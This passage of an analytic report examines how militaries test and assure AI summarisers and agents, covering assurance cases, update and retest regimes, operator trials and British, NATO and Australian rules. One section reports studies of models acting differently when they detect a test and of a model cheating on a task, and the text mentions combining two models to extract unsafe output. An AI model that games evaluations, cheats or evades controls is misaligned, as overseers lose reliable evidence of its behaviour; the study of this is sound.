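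Agents make retesting after updates harder. Google's Agent Designer lets staff without programming skills build agents on GenAI.mil by describing them in ordinary language, according to ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government*. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, puts the number of agents at more than half a million, well above the official figure of 100,000 from mid-2026. If a model update broke one agent in a hundred, at least 1,000 would be affected, and their builders might have no test cases to detect the fault. No public account seems to describe regression tests, drift alarms or rollback for these agents.

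Most of the work is administrative, so the stakes are lower than they appear from the numbers. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, an industry adviser says the Pentagon is using agents for paperwork and not at "the pointy end of the spear". Light monitoring is defensible for an agent that drafts award citations, but would be much harder to defend for one that suggests targets to a commander. In GAO's survey, officials on three military AI projects did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects after deployment.

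### Freezing a version or updating it

A headquarters that freezes its summariser keeps its test evidence valid for longer and gives officers time to learn how the system behaves. But known flaws remain, as do any that an enemy has found. The model also becomes outdated, because its training data stop at a fixed date and new weapons and units keep appearing. Retrieved reports can fill some of the gaps in its knowledge. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes.

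Frequent updates fix known flaws sooner and deliver better models, but each one weakens the case for relying on earlier test results. The Pentagon's 30-day deployment target leaves time to rerun a frozen set of test cases, but probably not to run a long operator trial. Updating is the better choice when errors are easy to see and undo. When an error could send a brigade the wrong way, a commander has good reason to keep a version whose failures the staff knows, unless one of those failures is serious enough to justify the risk of a new model.

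Staged release limits the harm from a bad update by giving it to a few users first, but faults take longer to detect. If several headquarters together produce 1,000 summaries a day and 5% come from the new version, a fault that affects one in 1,000 of the new version's summaries will appear about once every 20 days.

In parallel running, both versions answer the same live questions, but officers see only the old version's answers. Testers get paired results on real work without exposing anyone to the new version's mistakes. However, this method takes twice the computing, requires experts to compare the answers, and doesn't show how officers would react to the new ones. When the models are agents that take actions, the new version has to work with simulated tools, because two agents can't both send the same order.

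The President's memorandum calls for notice of material changes. A contract can also require the vendor to keep the old version available while the government tests the new one. The vendor will probably charge for that, and an urgent security fix may have to be installed before testing is finished. If the Pentagon's eight vendors together released a new model every 11 days, a 30-day notice period would mean testers had two or three models to examine at any time.

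Richard and colleagues also suggest approving a limited range of changes in advance, and retesting whenever a system's behaviour shifts, even if nobody has declared a change. For example, a headquarters might accept any filter update that passes the frozen test cases but require a new operator trial for a new model. That would save testers' time, provided the changes approved in advance are in fact minor.

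## From test results to a decision to field

By this stage the headquarters has test scores, a red-team report, a security approval and the results of an operator trial. These describe the summariser as it was during the tests, but the official who decides whether to field it needs to know how it will perform next month. An assurance case is meant to connect the test results to that future performance. It consists of claims about the system, the evidence for them, and an argument for why the evidence supports them.

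Richard and colleagues argue that a program needs claims, evidence and a sound argument connecting them. Unsupported claims give no reason for confidence, and evidence doesn't help anyone decide unless it is tied to a claim. They worry most about programs that lack only the sound argument, because these look assured although nobody has checked whether the test results apply in service.

### An assurance case for the report summariser

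A headquarters might claim that the morning summary mentions every reported movement of a battalion or larger at least 99% of the time. To test this, testers choose 299 nights at random from the last two years' records, run the summariser once on each, and have experts compare every summary with its source reports. If the experts find no omissions, the result is enough under the failure-free formula to support the claim with 95% confidence for nights like those sampled.

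The argument has to extend this result from past nights to future ones, and it has at least four steps.

| Step in the argument | What would support it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Future nights resemble the test nights | Random choice of nights from the records | An offensive that multiplies the number of reports |
| The system in service is the one in the tests | A version log and a contract that bars silent changes | A vendor update |
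| The experts would have noticed an omission | Planted omissions that the experts caught | Tired experts, or reports that are hard to interpret |
| The summariser behaves the same outside tests | A comparison with summaries logged in service | A model that recognises a test |

Some gaps weaken the claim only slightly. If the experts catch only 80% of omissions, 299 clean runs still support a success rate of about 98.8%. But a gap in the first step can invalidate the claim. Suppose no more than 300 reports arrived on any test night, and the search software gives the model the 30 most relevant passages, each describing one movement. On the first night of an offensive, 3,000 reports arrive, and 60 of them describe different battalions on the move. The model receives passages on at most 30 of those movements, so its summary will omit at least half of them.

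Every test result is still correct, and testing more nights from the same records would not have revealed the problem. The argument failed because it was based on the assumption that the number of reports didn't matter. The headquarters can write new tests for busy nights, or it can narrow the claim to nights with no more than 300 reports.

### The study of 240 testing practices

In an August 2026 study, Richard and colleagues looked for gaps like this in military testing as a whole. They screened 26 documents on testing, assuring or certifying AI and autonomous systems, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice only if the document described what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life and against what criterion. The practices covered eight subjects, from basic performance to security and human-machine teaming. The researchers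 also interviewed a dozen people who work on military testing, procurement, AI evaluation or policy.

They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They kept eight of these assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

| What established tests assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent devises new actions, and similar requests can lead to very different ones |
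| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its own sources as it works |
| The connected tools and platforms stay the same | The set can grow after approval |
| Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so early differences spread |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour with no declared change |
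| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text, so nobody can specify their interfaces in advance |
| An operator can understand the system and step in in time | Agents are opaque, change over time and act quickly |

One of their scenarios shows the trouble with sorting behaviour into classes. An agent proposes reassigning two units. One is a maintenance unit that would change support areas. The other is screening the main attack, and moving it would expose the attacking force an hour before it sets off. A tester who sorted actions by type would put both in the class "reassign a unit", test one and learn nothing about the other.

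An agent that reorders a command's priorities may be responding to new intelligence, or it may have misread the commander's intent, and its output looks the same in both cases. When several agents work together, their outputs can conflict even if each is sound on its own. For example, three subagents working on parts of the same plan might produce a supply plan, a strike option and a reconnaissance plan that assume the same forces are in different places. Testing each subagent separately would not find the contradiction.

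### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods can't support a broad claim that a whole agent system will behave acceptably, and propose ten narrower claims instead. Three are about what the agent may do: that commanders rely on it only for a stated role and context, that testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks fine, and that software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before the agent carries them out.

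The practice of stating a system's role and context comes from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for and test within those limits. Conditions in war are harder to describe in advance, and an enemy has every reason to push the system outside them. To recognise bad plans, someone must judge the whole trajectory, which takes experts a long time. Language models are faster, but Richard and colleagues would use them only to sort cases, not to certify systems. They cite research in which rewriting an agent's recorded reasoning without changing its actions raised the model judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Fixed rules are probably the easiest of the three to support. Ordinary software can enforce "send no order without an officer's approval code", but not "never mislead the commander".

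Three more claims are that, once an agent is in service, testers can tell a real change in its behaviour from normal variation between runs, trace the change to its cause, and correct it everywhere in time for the mission. To find the cause, they can alter one item in the agent's memory, hold everything else constant, and see whether its behaviour changes. Correction looks harder, because an agent can retain outdated information alongside its replacement and be unable to identify which is current.

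The remaining four are about groups of agents. Tests of the whole group confirm what tests of single agents suggested, and testers can observe the messages between agents, trace a failure back to its origin, and detect behaviour that appears only in the group. A group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. In one experiment, a malicious user got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

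Even these claims depend on immature methods. Many exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated those in military command. The study is an analysis of documents, and Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and what the methods assume, so they show where an argument could fail but not how often it does. Classified programs may have closed some of the gaps. Richard and colleagues also chose their interviewees through personal contacts, and they excluded systems that give single answers without memory, so the study doesn't cover the simplest version of the summariser.

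The paper's largest omission is human supervision. It lists supervision among the eight assumptions but doesn't assess how testers could support that assumption. The evidence would have to come from experiments on people, which the paper does not review, and nobody can judge whether operators trust a system the right amount until testers have measured its normal performance. Until then, according to the paper, the promise of human oversight rests on "the presence of an operator rather than on evidence that oversight is exercised".

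### Models that behave differently when they detect a test

None of the eight assumptions deals specifically with a model that recognises a test and acts differently because of it. The OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test was about respecting warnings and the real work came from coding logs. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being under test in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

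The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed it was about resisting planted instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for one. In a separate experiment, telling models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved scores substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

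Other models seem to behave better when the prompt mentions the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to elicit cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

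Anthropic's audit of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice. Another blogger, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about the size or direction of the effect. The wider evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

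Testers can't correct for a model detecting a test by allowing a safety margin, because the effect may raise or lower its score depending on what it infers. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. So even if a test is a poor basis for a claim of 99%, which estimates how often a model will break a rule in service, it may still be useful for choosing between two models.

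Military exercises contain many clues that a model could use to recognise a test, such as invented place names and unusually tidy reports. The summariser is probably less affected than an agent, because most omissions from a summary are mistakes rather than choices. Testers can check this by comparing its failure rate on scripted nights with its rate on similar real ones. They would have to repeat the check for each new model, since OpenAI warns that the next generation may recognise a test as artificial even if the previous one did not.

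### The 2025 framework for Pentagon AI

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposed using assurance cases more than a year before the study of 240 practices. Five of its seven authors worked at the Pentagon's CDAO. The top-level claim in its assurance case is that a system used within its defined scope will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in use. A program first defines its claims and writes an assurance plan, then tests and improves the system until the relevant people accept the case. Once the system is in service, the program monitors it and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and when an unexpected risk may have appeared.

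A single case can combine evidence that separate offices now collect. A security team may check a robot's software for known weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanics, and neither tests whether a doctored image could make the robot swerve. Kapusta and colleagues also expect the framework to speed up fielding, because developers would no longer repeat tests or rewrite the same results for each office.

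Both papers call for claims, evidence and an argument, but the framework's top-level claim is of the broad kind that Richard and colleagues think current methods can't support for agents. A program could satisfy both papers by defining the scope very narrowly and dividing the top claim into smaller ones like the ten above. The framework allows this, but it sets no pass marks, test methods or responsibilities, and developers set the criteria by which others will judge their system. It also counts a system as "assured" once the relevant people are sufficiently confident and have accepted the case, so a system with a weak case could qualify if those people were still confident enough to accept it. Slow growth in an agent's memory isn't a major change, so only monitoring or the regular reassessment would catch a fault in that memory.

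### Fielding a system on incomplete evidence

An official whose evidence is incomplete can still field the summariser with restrictions. The most direct restriction is to limit its operating envelope, which is the set of tasks, users, data and conditions the approval covers. This reduces risk if the tests cover what is inside the limit and something other than the model enforces it. For example, software can count the night's reports and switch the summariser off above 300, but it can't reliably tell whether an officer's question is routine. The headquarters also needs another way to produce the summary when the summariser is off, or officers will bypass the limit on the busiest night.

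US Army Cyber Command is gradually expanding what its AI agents are allowed to do. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that staff check all the agents' work and decide daily and weekly which tasks agents could do alone. An agent must also pass a job qualification before its first mission, according to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*. Neither article gives error rates. This approach is sound if the command bases each expansion on results from the new task, because a good record at analysing logs is weak evidence that an agent can safely take part in an attack.

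Requiring a person to confirm each output helps only if that person can recognise an error, has time to look for it and is free to reject the output. Suppose an agent makes 500 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and 2% of them are wrong. One officer reviewing them all has about 58 seconds for each. If he catches half the errors, five wrong recommendations get through, and if he approves everything, all ten do. Evaluators can't tell which is happening from his approval rate. Richard and colleagues point out that approvals rise both when a system improves and when approving becomes routine, and they recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Planting errors, as in the operator trials, would measure more directly how many he catches.

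An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed fault can last. If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day and only the renewal test can find it, it lasts 45 days on average under a 90-day approval and 15 days under a 30-day one. This works only if the renewal includes a test that can find the fault, the headquarters has people to run it, and the system stops when nobody renews the approval. Staff who depend on the summariser will be tempted to sign an extension without running the test. The approval should also lapse when the vendor changes the model, which could happen as early as the second day. Richard and colleagues leave open how large a change in behaviour should trigger a retest.

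Naming someone to accept the remaining risk can reduce harm, even though it doesn't make the summariser more accurate, if that person knows what the tests left out, has the power to withdraw the system and will have to answer for the result. A watch officer sees every summary but probably has to rely on a general, who may never read one, to withdraw the summariser. At Army Cyber Command the risk stays with commanders. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told reporters, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf."

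These restrictions can support each other. The official might approve the summariser for 60 days, only on nights with up to 300 reports. A second officer would search the reports directly for battalion movements, and the chief of intelligence would accept the risk. The search would catch some omissions at once and provide 60 nights of evidence for the decision on renewal.

### Whether assurance cases become paperwork

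Staff can write an assurance case after the decision, to justify it. A program with 30 days to deploy a model could copy the previous case, change the model's name and keep the sentence "test conditions were representative of operational use". Richard and colleagues themselves warn that test results may satisfy every process requirement without supporting any conclusion about the system in service. Kapusta and colleagues hope to add templates to their framework, which would save time but also make copying easier.

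Defenders can reply that a stated argument at least gives critics something to attack. If the file contains only a 99% pass rate, a reviewer can do little except ask for more runs. If it also states that the test nights resembled future ones, the reviewer can ask how many reports arrived on the busiest test night. The answer, 300, would expose the flaw in the summariser's case before an offensive did. After an accident, investigators can also use a written argument to see which assumption failed and who accepted it.

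The reply is convincing only if somebody outside the program reads the case and has the time and authority to reject it. The Pentagon has few such people left after halving the operational test office's staff. A practical check is to count how often reviewers reject a claim or make a program narrow it. If reviewers change nothing in a year of new models, the cases are probably a formality.

### What would meet the promise made for Agent Network

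On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon promised to test Agent Network rigorously during both development and fielding. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, CDAO leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands, and it builds on technology from Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The agents will not select or strike targets by themselves.

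The Pentagon also promised that commanders would "remain in charge of every decision". That promise needs support, because the agents choose which developments and options a commander sees. If they leave out the best option, their selection will have shaped his decision even though he makes it himself. Oversight may also be difficult. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official who does not work directly on Agent Network said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and that governing all the agents being built across the Pentagon will be nearly impossible.

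No test results for Agent Network appear to be public. The Pentagon has good reason to keep some of them secret, since a list of failures would show an enemy where to attack. It could still publish enough for outsiders to judge whether it had kept the promise:

- the claims that the tests were meant to support, and any that testers rejected
- who ran the operational test, and whether they were independent of CDAO
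- how many complete missions the agents ran, and how many they failed
- whether the version in service is the version in the tests
- what share of planted errors the commanders' staffs caught
- when the approval expires, and who accepts the remaining risk.

OpenAI has agreed to something similar with outside assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo will assess four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. It will then publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo may explain how any removals weaken its conclusions. The blogger welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of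 the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

The same terms could work for a classified system. An independent test office would keep the evidence secret but publish each claim, the office's verdict on it, and how far secrecy prevents readers from checking it. If the Pentagon said only that Agent Network had passed its tests, outsiders could not tell what the tests covered.

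## How allied militaries assure AI systems

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets binding rules for military AI. It covers language models, which the Pentagon's manual excludes, so a British headquarters that wanted the watch officer's summariser would have to follow it. The rules apply to every stage of a system's life, from the first idea to disposal.

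### What JSP 936 covers

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. It covers, for example, language models in personnel software and tools that propose courses of action. Office assistants such as Microsoft Copilot are exempt when the risk from their output is low. The exemption depends on the use, so an officer who has an exempt assistant summarise patrol reports is using it for a task nobody has tested it on.

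The directive warns that generative AI can mislead operators with wrong but believable answers. Any document produced with AI's help must say so. Teams should identify what other sources of information an operator has, since an operator with no other source is likely to depend heavily on the AI.

There is no required number of runs or pass mark. Under the directive's definition, a reliable system doesn't need to be entirely predictable, as long as its behaviour meets the intended outcome within acceptable limits. Teams must set performance targets and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The summariser's team would have to decide whether a 90% success rate was good enough, which takes 29 runs without a failure to demonstrate, or whether it needed 99%, which takes 299.

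### Who accepts the risk

The people who own a system's risks must judge whether the evidence for it is adequate, and must keep doing so while it is in service. Each major part of British defence must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that its AI projects have proper assurance. Each part's executive board reports on this every year to the ministry's second permanent under secretary, a top civil servant, and must have evidence that auditors can check.

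Approval moves up the hierarchy as the ethical risk rises. Each part of defence can approve its own uses of AI when the risk is minor or moderate. Uses with major risk go to a ministry-wide body, such as the investment committee. Those with severe or critical risk go to the second permanent under secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

Teams rate the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended, which could easily make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the summariser leaves out an important report one morning in 20, and an officer checks each summary as a safeguard. If he catches 90% of the omissions, one gets through about every 200 mornings, but if he catches only 10%, one gets through about every 22. A team that assumed he would catch 90% might approve the summariser on its own authority, when a 10% catch rate would have required a decision from the investment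 committee.

Only an operator trial with planted errors would show which figure is more accurate, but the first rating comes at the start of a project, before any trial. JSP 936 requires teams to manage risk throughout a system's life, so a team could redo the rating after the trial. Making this repeat rating compulsory would be sensible.

### What evidence a team needs

A British team must use different data for training, for the developers' own tests and for checks by a separate verification team. Testing must cover the whole range of conditions the system is meant for, including realistic edge cases, and show that the system behaves safely when given input outside that range.

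If a system replaces people, the team may be able to argue that it is no riskier than the people it replaces. To argue this for the summariser, the headquarters would need to know how many armoured columns its officers missed without it. An operator trial measures this by including crews who work without the system.

The directive requires as much confidence in a bought model as in one the ministry built. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, repeated this in a parliamentary answer in October 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). The standard is demanding for a commercial language model because teams must document where all the training and test data came from, including whether it was collected legally. A vendor that trained its model on much of the public internet is unlikely to be able to provide that information.

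JSP 936 lets a team adapt a requirement it can't meet, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk. Most commercial language models would probably need such an exception for their training data. The cover note describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Some systems will still be too hard to assure, and the directive forbids the ministry to adopt them.

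### How far Britain has put this into practice

The British Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were among the first to apply the policy. Both briefed an outside ethics panel on their progress, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The minutes also record a warning that "Responsible AI is not free" and needs a budget for training and technical assurance.

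The guidance that goes with the directive is only partly public. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a discussion tool made with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, says that the toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not available to the public. The discussion tool is meant to get project teams talking about the ministry's ethical principles and is not a test procedure.

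In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook for practitioners. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that it provides templates for model cards and for system cards, which cover the whole system around a model. The handbook treats assurance as a cycle that teams repeat and sets out whom to consult at each stage. A summariser's system card would be a good place to record the model version and the 300-report limit from the assurance case, though the card's value would depend on the quality of the tests behind it.

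For a 2026 paper, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of JSP 936, the UK defence directive on AI, but not finished projects. They identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that the directive is a foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills.

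The UK has many AI systems to assess. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* counts 26 suppliers with contracts to provide AI decision support to the Army's ASGARD programme. But no completed JSP 936 assessment of a language model appears to be public, so outsiders can't see how strictly anyone applies the published rules.

Outside companies could do some of the assurance work, but *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) finds that the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them are both limited.

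### Comparing models in the AI Model Arena

Britain's most concrete step towards common tests is the AI Model Arena, a platform where suppliers can try their models on military tasks. The Ministry of Defence announced it in November 2025 in *Launching the AI Model Arena*. The Defence AI Centre developed it with the British company Advai, building on earlier work in which the Royal Navy compared several suppliers' models. The Arena can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* reports that it went live in March 2026.

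The winner among that many models was probably partly lucky. If 100 models were each right 90% of the time, and each answered 400 questions with independent errors, the best score would be about 94% by chance. The ministry should retest the leading models on fresh questions before it relies on their scores.

The ministry presents the Arena as a first filter, with fuller testing before deployment. In the same announcement, it predicts that the approach will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques", but faster. This is hard to accept for a model that writes summaries, because testing models, however many, doesn't show what officers do with a bad summary.

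### Testing as a continuous activity

The UK Ministry of Defence's vision document for testing in general, *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, argues that some systems will need updates within minutes or hours and that testing increasingly "doesn't need to be a segregated gateway activity". Testers would give developers feedback throughout a system's life and draw on data from exercises and operations.

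Continuous feedback would suit a model that changes every few weeks but, unlike a gateway, it may not give anyone the chance to refuse a bad system. According to the document itself, constant development could also exceed the available test capacity. Updates would then either wait or go ahead with less testing.

So far these are mostly plans. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Test and Evaluation* (2024) shares the initiatives "without prejudice or commitment". The ministry has put only a little money into new methods. The Defence and Security Accelerator's *Delivering Future Advantage Through Testing and Evaluation* offered £1 million in total for deployable test equipment and new approaches to regulation.

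British trials so far have produced more evidence about other kinds of AI than about general-purpose models. Janes reports that Project Zeus tests autonomous systems in a simulated copy of a range, then checks the results on the real one. Its developers demonstrated it to Dstl over three days in Wales. Dstl's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land sea and air* describes collecting data for future systems that would filter information for troops. Neither source gives an error rate for a language model.

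### NATO and Australia

NATO members could avoid much repeated work by agreeing on a common test standard. According to JSP 936, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in November 2024, along with advice on managing risk. Britain supports the board and planned to use its results in later versions of JSP 936.

A certificate confirming that a supplier had followed good procedures would give a British officer some reassurance about the supplier, but he still wouldn't know how often the summariser misses a column. A certificate that covered this would have to name the model version, the task and the conditions, and it would lapse when any of them changed.

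A handbook from the JAPCC, an air power centre that advises NATO commands, recommends human oversight and "rigorous validation protocols". *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025), a Finnish paper presented at a NATO symposium, describes two NATO research groups on language models. One set out to evaluate commercial models for military use and the other to establish what they could be used for.

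The Finnish researchers, Johansson and Riihonen, also saw a model's answers vary. They asked Microsoft Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarise, and when they repeated the conversation on another day, it added after-action reviews and field exercises to its list. Two conversations are too few to show how often this happens, but the researchers took it as a reason for extensive testing before any military use.

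In 2025 NATO bought its own version of Maven. The American accuracy figures from 2024 would be a poor guide to how well this version works, because NATO staff work in many languages and under different national rules. NATO would need its own tests with its own staff.

Australia has a policy on military AI but has published little about how it will test AI systems. The Australian Department of Defence released its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in March 2026. According to the department's website, the military must use AI lawfully, follow principles that include reliability and individual accountability, and apply controls in proportion to the risk. The policy fills a gap left by the civilian government's AI policy, which exempts the defence portfolio (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026).

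Australia's Defence AI Centre has helped produce a register of AI systems, a playbook, and training for the senior leaders who will be accountable for those systems, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Supporting decision advantage with the Defence AI Centre*. A register is a sensible start because the military can't retest systems it doesn't know it has. But no public Australian procedure appears to explain how to test a model whose answers vary.

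### How the rules compare

The table compares JSP 936 with Australia's policy, as its official summary describes it, and with the Pentagon's AI manual.

| | Britain | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, though teams can adapt it | Broad obligations | Yes, with exceptions |
| Who tests? | Developers, then a separate verification team | Summary names no tester | Developers, then military test agencies |
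| General-purpose models? | Yes, except low-risk office tools | Covered as AI in general | Generative AI excluded |
| What triggers a new test? | An update, a move to another system, or a substantive change to the host system | Summary names no trigger | Criteria that each program sets |

Britain has the widest coverage of the three, but its testers may be less independent than the American ones. JSP 936 requires a separate verification team but does not require it to come from outside the project or the supplier. It recommends an independent ethics check for large or risky projects but does not make one compulsory.

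Britain's triggers also depend on somebody knowing about the change, so they could miss a vendor's unannounced update or an agent's growing memory. Monitoring could catch both, but while JSP 936 requires teams to monitor a system's performance and its surroundings, each team decides how often. An operational system that behaves unacceptably must come out of use until the right officials have reviewed it.

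### Whether one ally can accept another's results

The peace research institute SIPRI (2026) observes that states rushing to buy military AI are trying different methods of assuring that it is lawful, safe and reliable. These differences matter when allies fight together. If American testers ran the summariser on 299 nights without finding an omission, a British brigade under the same headquarters would like to rely on that result instead of repeating the tests.

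Richard and colleagues explain that test evidence supports a claim about a system in service only as far as the tested system, the test conditions, the points testers sampled, and the measures they chose match real use. Each ally in a coalition has to make that comparison separately.

| What differs for the second ally | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The mix of data | Recalculate the score from results for each type of data |
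| The rules of engagement | Have its own lawyers re-mark the recorded answers |
| The model version | Run the same test cases on its own version |
| The staff who use it | Hold a new operator trial |

Differences in data are the easiest to deal with, as long as the first ally shares results by condition. Suppose the summariser picks up 99% of the movements that patrols report and 90% of those that drones report. If nine in ten American reports come from patrols, its overall score will be 98.1%. For a brigade that gets half of its reports from drones, the British can calculate a score of 94.5% from the same results without running another test. But if they also use a type of sensor that the Americans never tested, they can't calculate the overall score from the American results.

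The correct answer depends on the rules of engagement, so an American lawyer might accept a proposed strike that British rules forbid. If American lawyers accept 95% of a model's plans, British lawyers can't tell from that score how many of those plans they would have rejected, so they need to see the plans. Re-marking 299 answers at 15 minutes each would take about 75 hours, while writing 299 new scenarios would take about 1,200 hours if each took four hours, as WARBENCH's did.

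Re-marking works less well for agents. If an agent takes a step that British rules forbid, its later steps depend on that one, so the rest of the record doesn't show what it would have done under British rules. The testers would have to run the task again with those rules in force.

A different model version also needs new runs, and a short check can mislead. Twenty-nine clean runs on the British version would support a success rate of only 90%, below the 99% that the Americans had demonstrated. If the British used the Bayesian method described earlier and counted each American run as half of one of their own, they would still need 149 clean runs on their version to support 99%. The more the two versions differ, the harder it is to justify giving the American runs even half weight.

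Allies can misread each other's terms. In Britain's JSP 936, "test data" are what developers use to decide when a model is trained well enough, which is closer to what the Pentagon calls validation data. The independent set is called "verification data". An American who received a high "test" score from a British developer might think the model had passed an independent check when it hadn't.

Secrecy is a further obstacle, because test cases built from real intelligence reports could reveal what an ally's sources can see. Each ally could keep its cases to itself, run them on a copy of the other's system and return only the scores for each condition. Britain already has a simulation network for joint testing with other countries, separate from live operational networks. Sharing only the scores would still leave the lawyers without the answers they need to re-mark.

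In a trial in Britain in April 2023, the AUKUS partners (Australia, Britain and the United States) exchanged AI models and retrained target-recognition models while the drones carrying them were in flight. A joint test of a summariser would be harder, because the allies would first have to agree on what a good summary contains.

JSP 936 lets a British officer use an ally's results, but the Responsible AI Senior Officer must still be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before Britain uses it. When Britain shares its own AI, the officer "should" check, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with the same policy. The directive calls the details of working with partners "a live discussion". An ally that relies on American results also relies on the American test offices, which have lost many of their staff.

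An ally's model can also influence British decisions without Britain using it. The American headquarters might send the brigade a summary written by its model, and British staff might run that text through their own. If each model keeps 95% of the important movements, and their omissions are independent, about 90% remain after both. British documents must say when AI helped to produce them, but an ally's summary might arrive without that label, and the British officer wouldn't know to check it.

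## Which steps take longest and which a war would cut first

A headquarters may wait a year or more for permission to run the summariser on its secret network, but could test how well it works in a few weeks. In a war, officials would probably still cut the performance tests first, because the summariser can't connect to the network without security approval but can start work immediately without the tests. Its summaries would look just like those from a tested system.

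### How long each step takes

Only some of the steps have public figures. The table lists these and a few estimates based on earlier examples, and marks the figures that come from a primary source (the people who did the work or wrote the rule).

| Step | Time | Primary source? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing test cases | 3 to 5 expert hours each | Yes, the WARBENCH paper |
| Sending a test plan for approval | At least 30 days before the test | Yes, a Pentagon instruction, for programs on the oversight list |
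| Scoring by experts | 5 minutes per summary | No, illustrative |
| Security approval | 12 to 18 months | None found |
| Accrediting a Pentagon computing site | 6 to 18 months, or over two years if classified or complex | None found |
| Operator trial | About two weeks for an Air Force sprint, including building the tools | Partly, official accounts of experiments |
| Retest after an update | 33 hours to score 400 cases | No, calculated at 5 minutes each |

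The figures for security approval and computing sites come from a War on the Rocks essay that argues for more testing capacity. No official average approval times appear to be public, so both figures are best read as one critic's estimates. A headquarters that had to accredit a new site for secret work and then get the summariser approved would need more than three years. In that time, a vendor that releases a model every three months would release at least a dozen.

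Among the steps that measure performance, writing the test cases takes longest. At WARBENCH's rate, 300 cases would take one expert 900 to 1,500 hours, or roughly five to nine months. Testers can reuse most of the cases for the next model, but they have to score every new model's answers.

Waiving rules removes only some of the delay. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its pace-setting projects, although the board that can waive requirements had existed for six months. The essay attributes this to shortages of engineers, computing and usable data, among other causes. A new engineer needs most of a year to get a security clearance, and waiving testing rules would not shorten that.

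### The nine-month wait for ChatGPT and Grok

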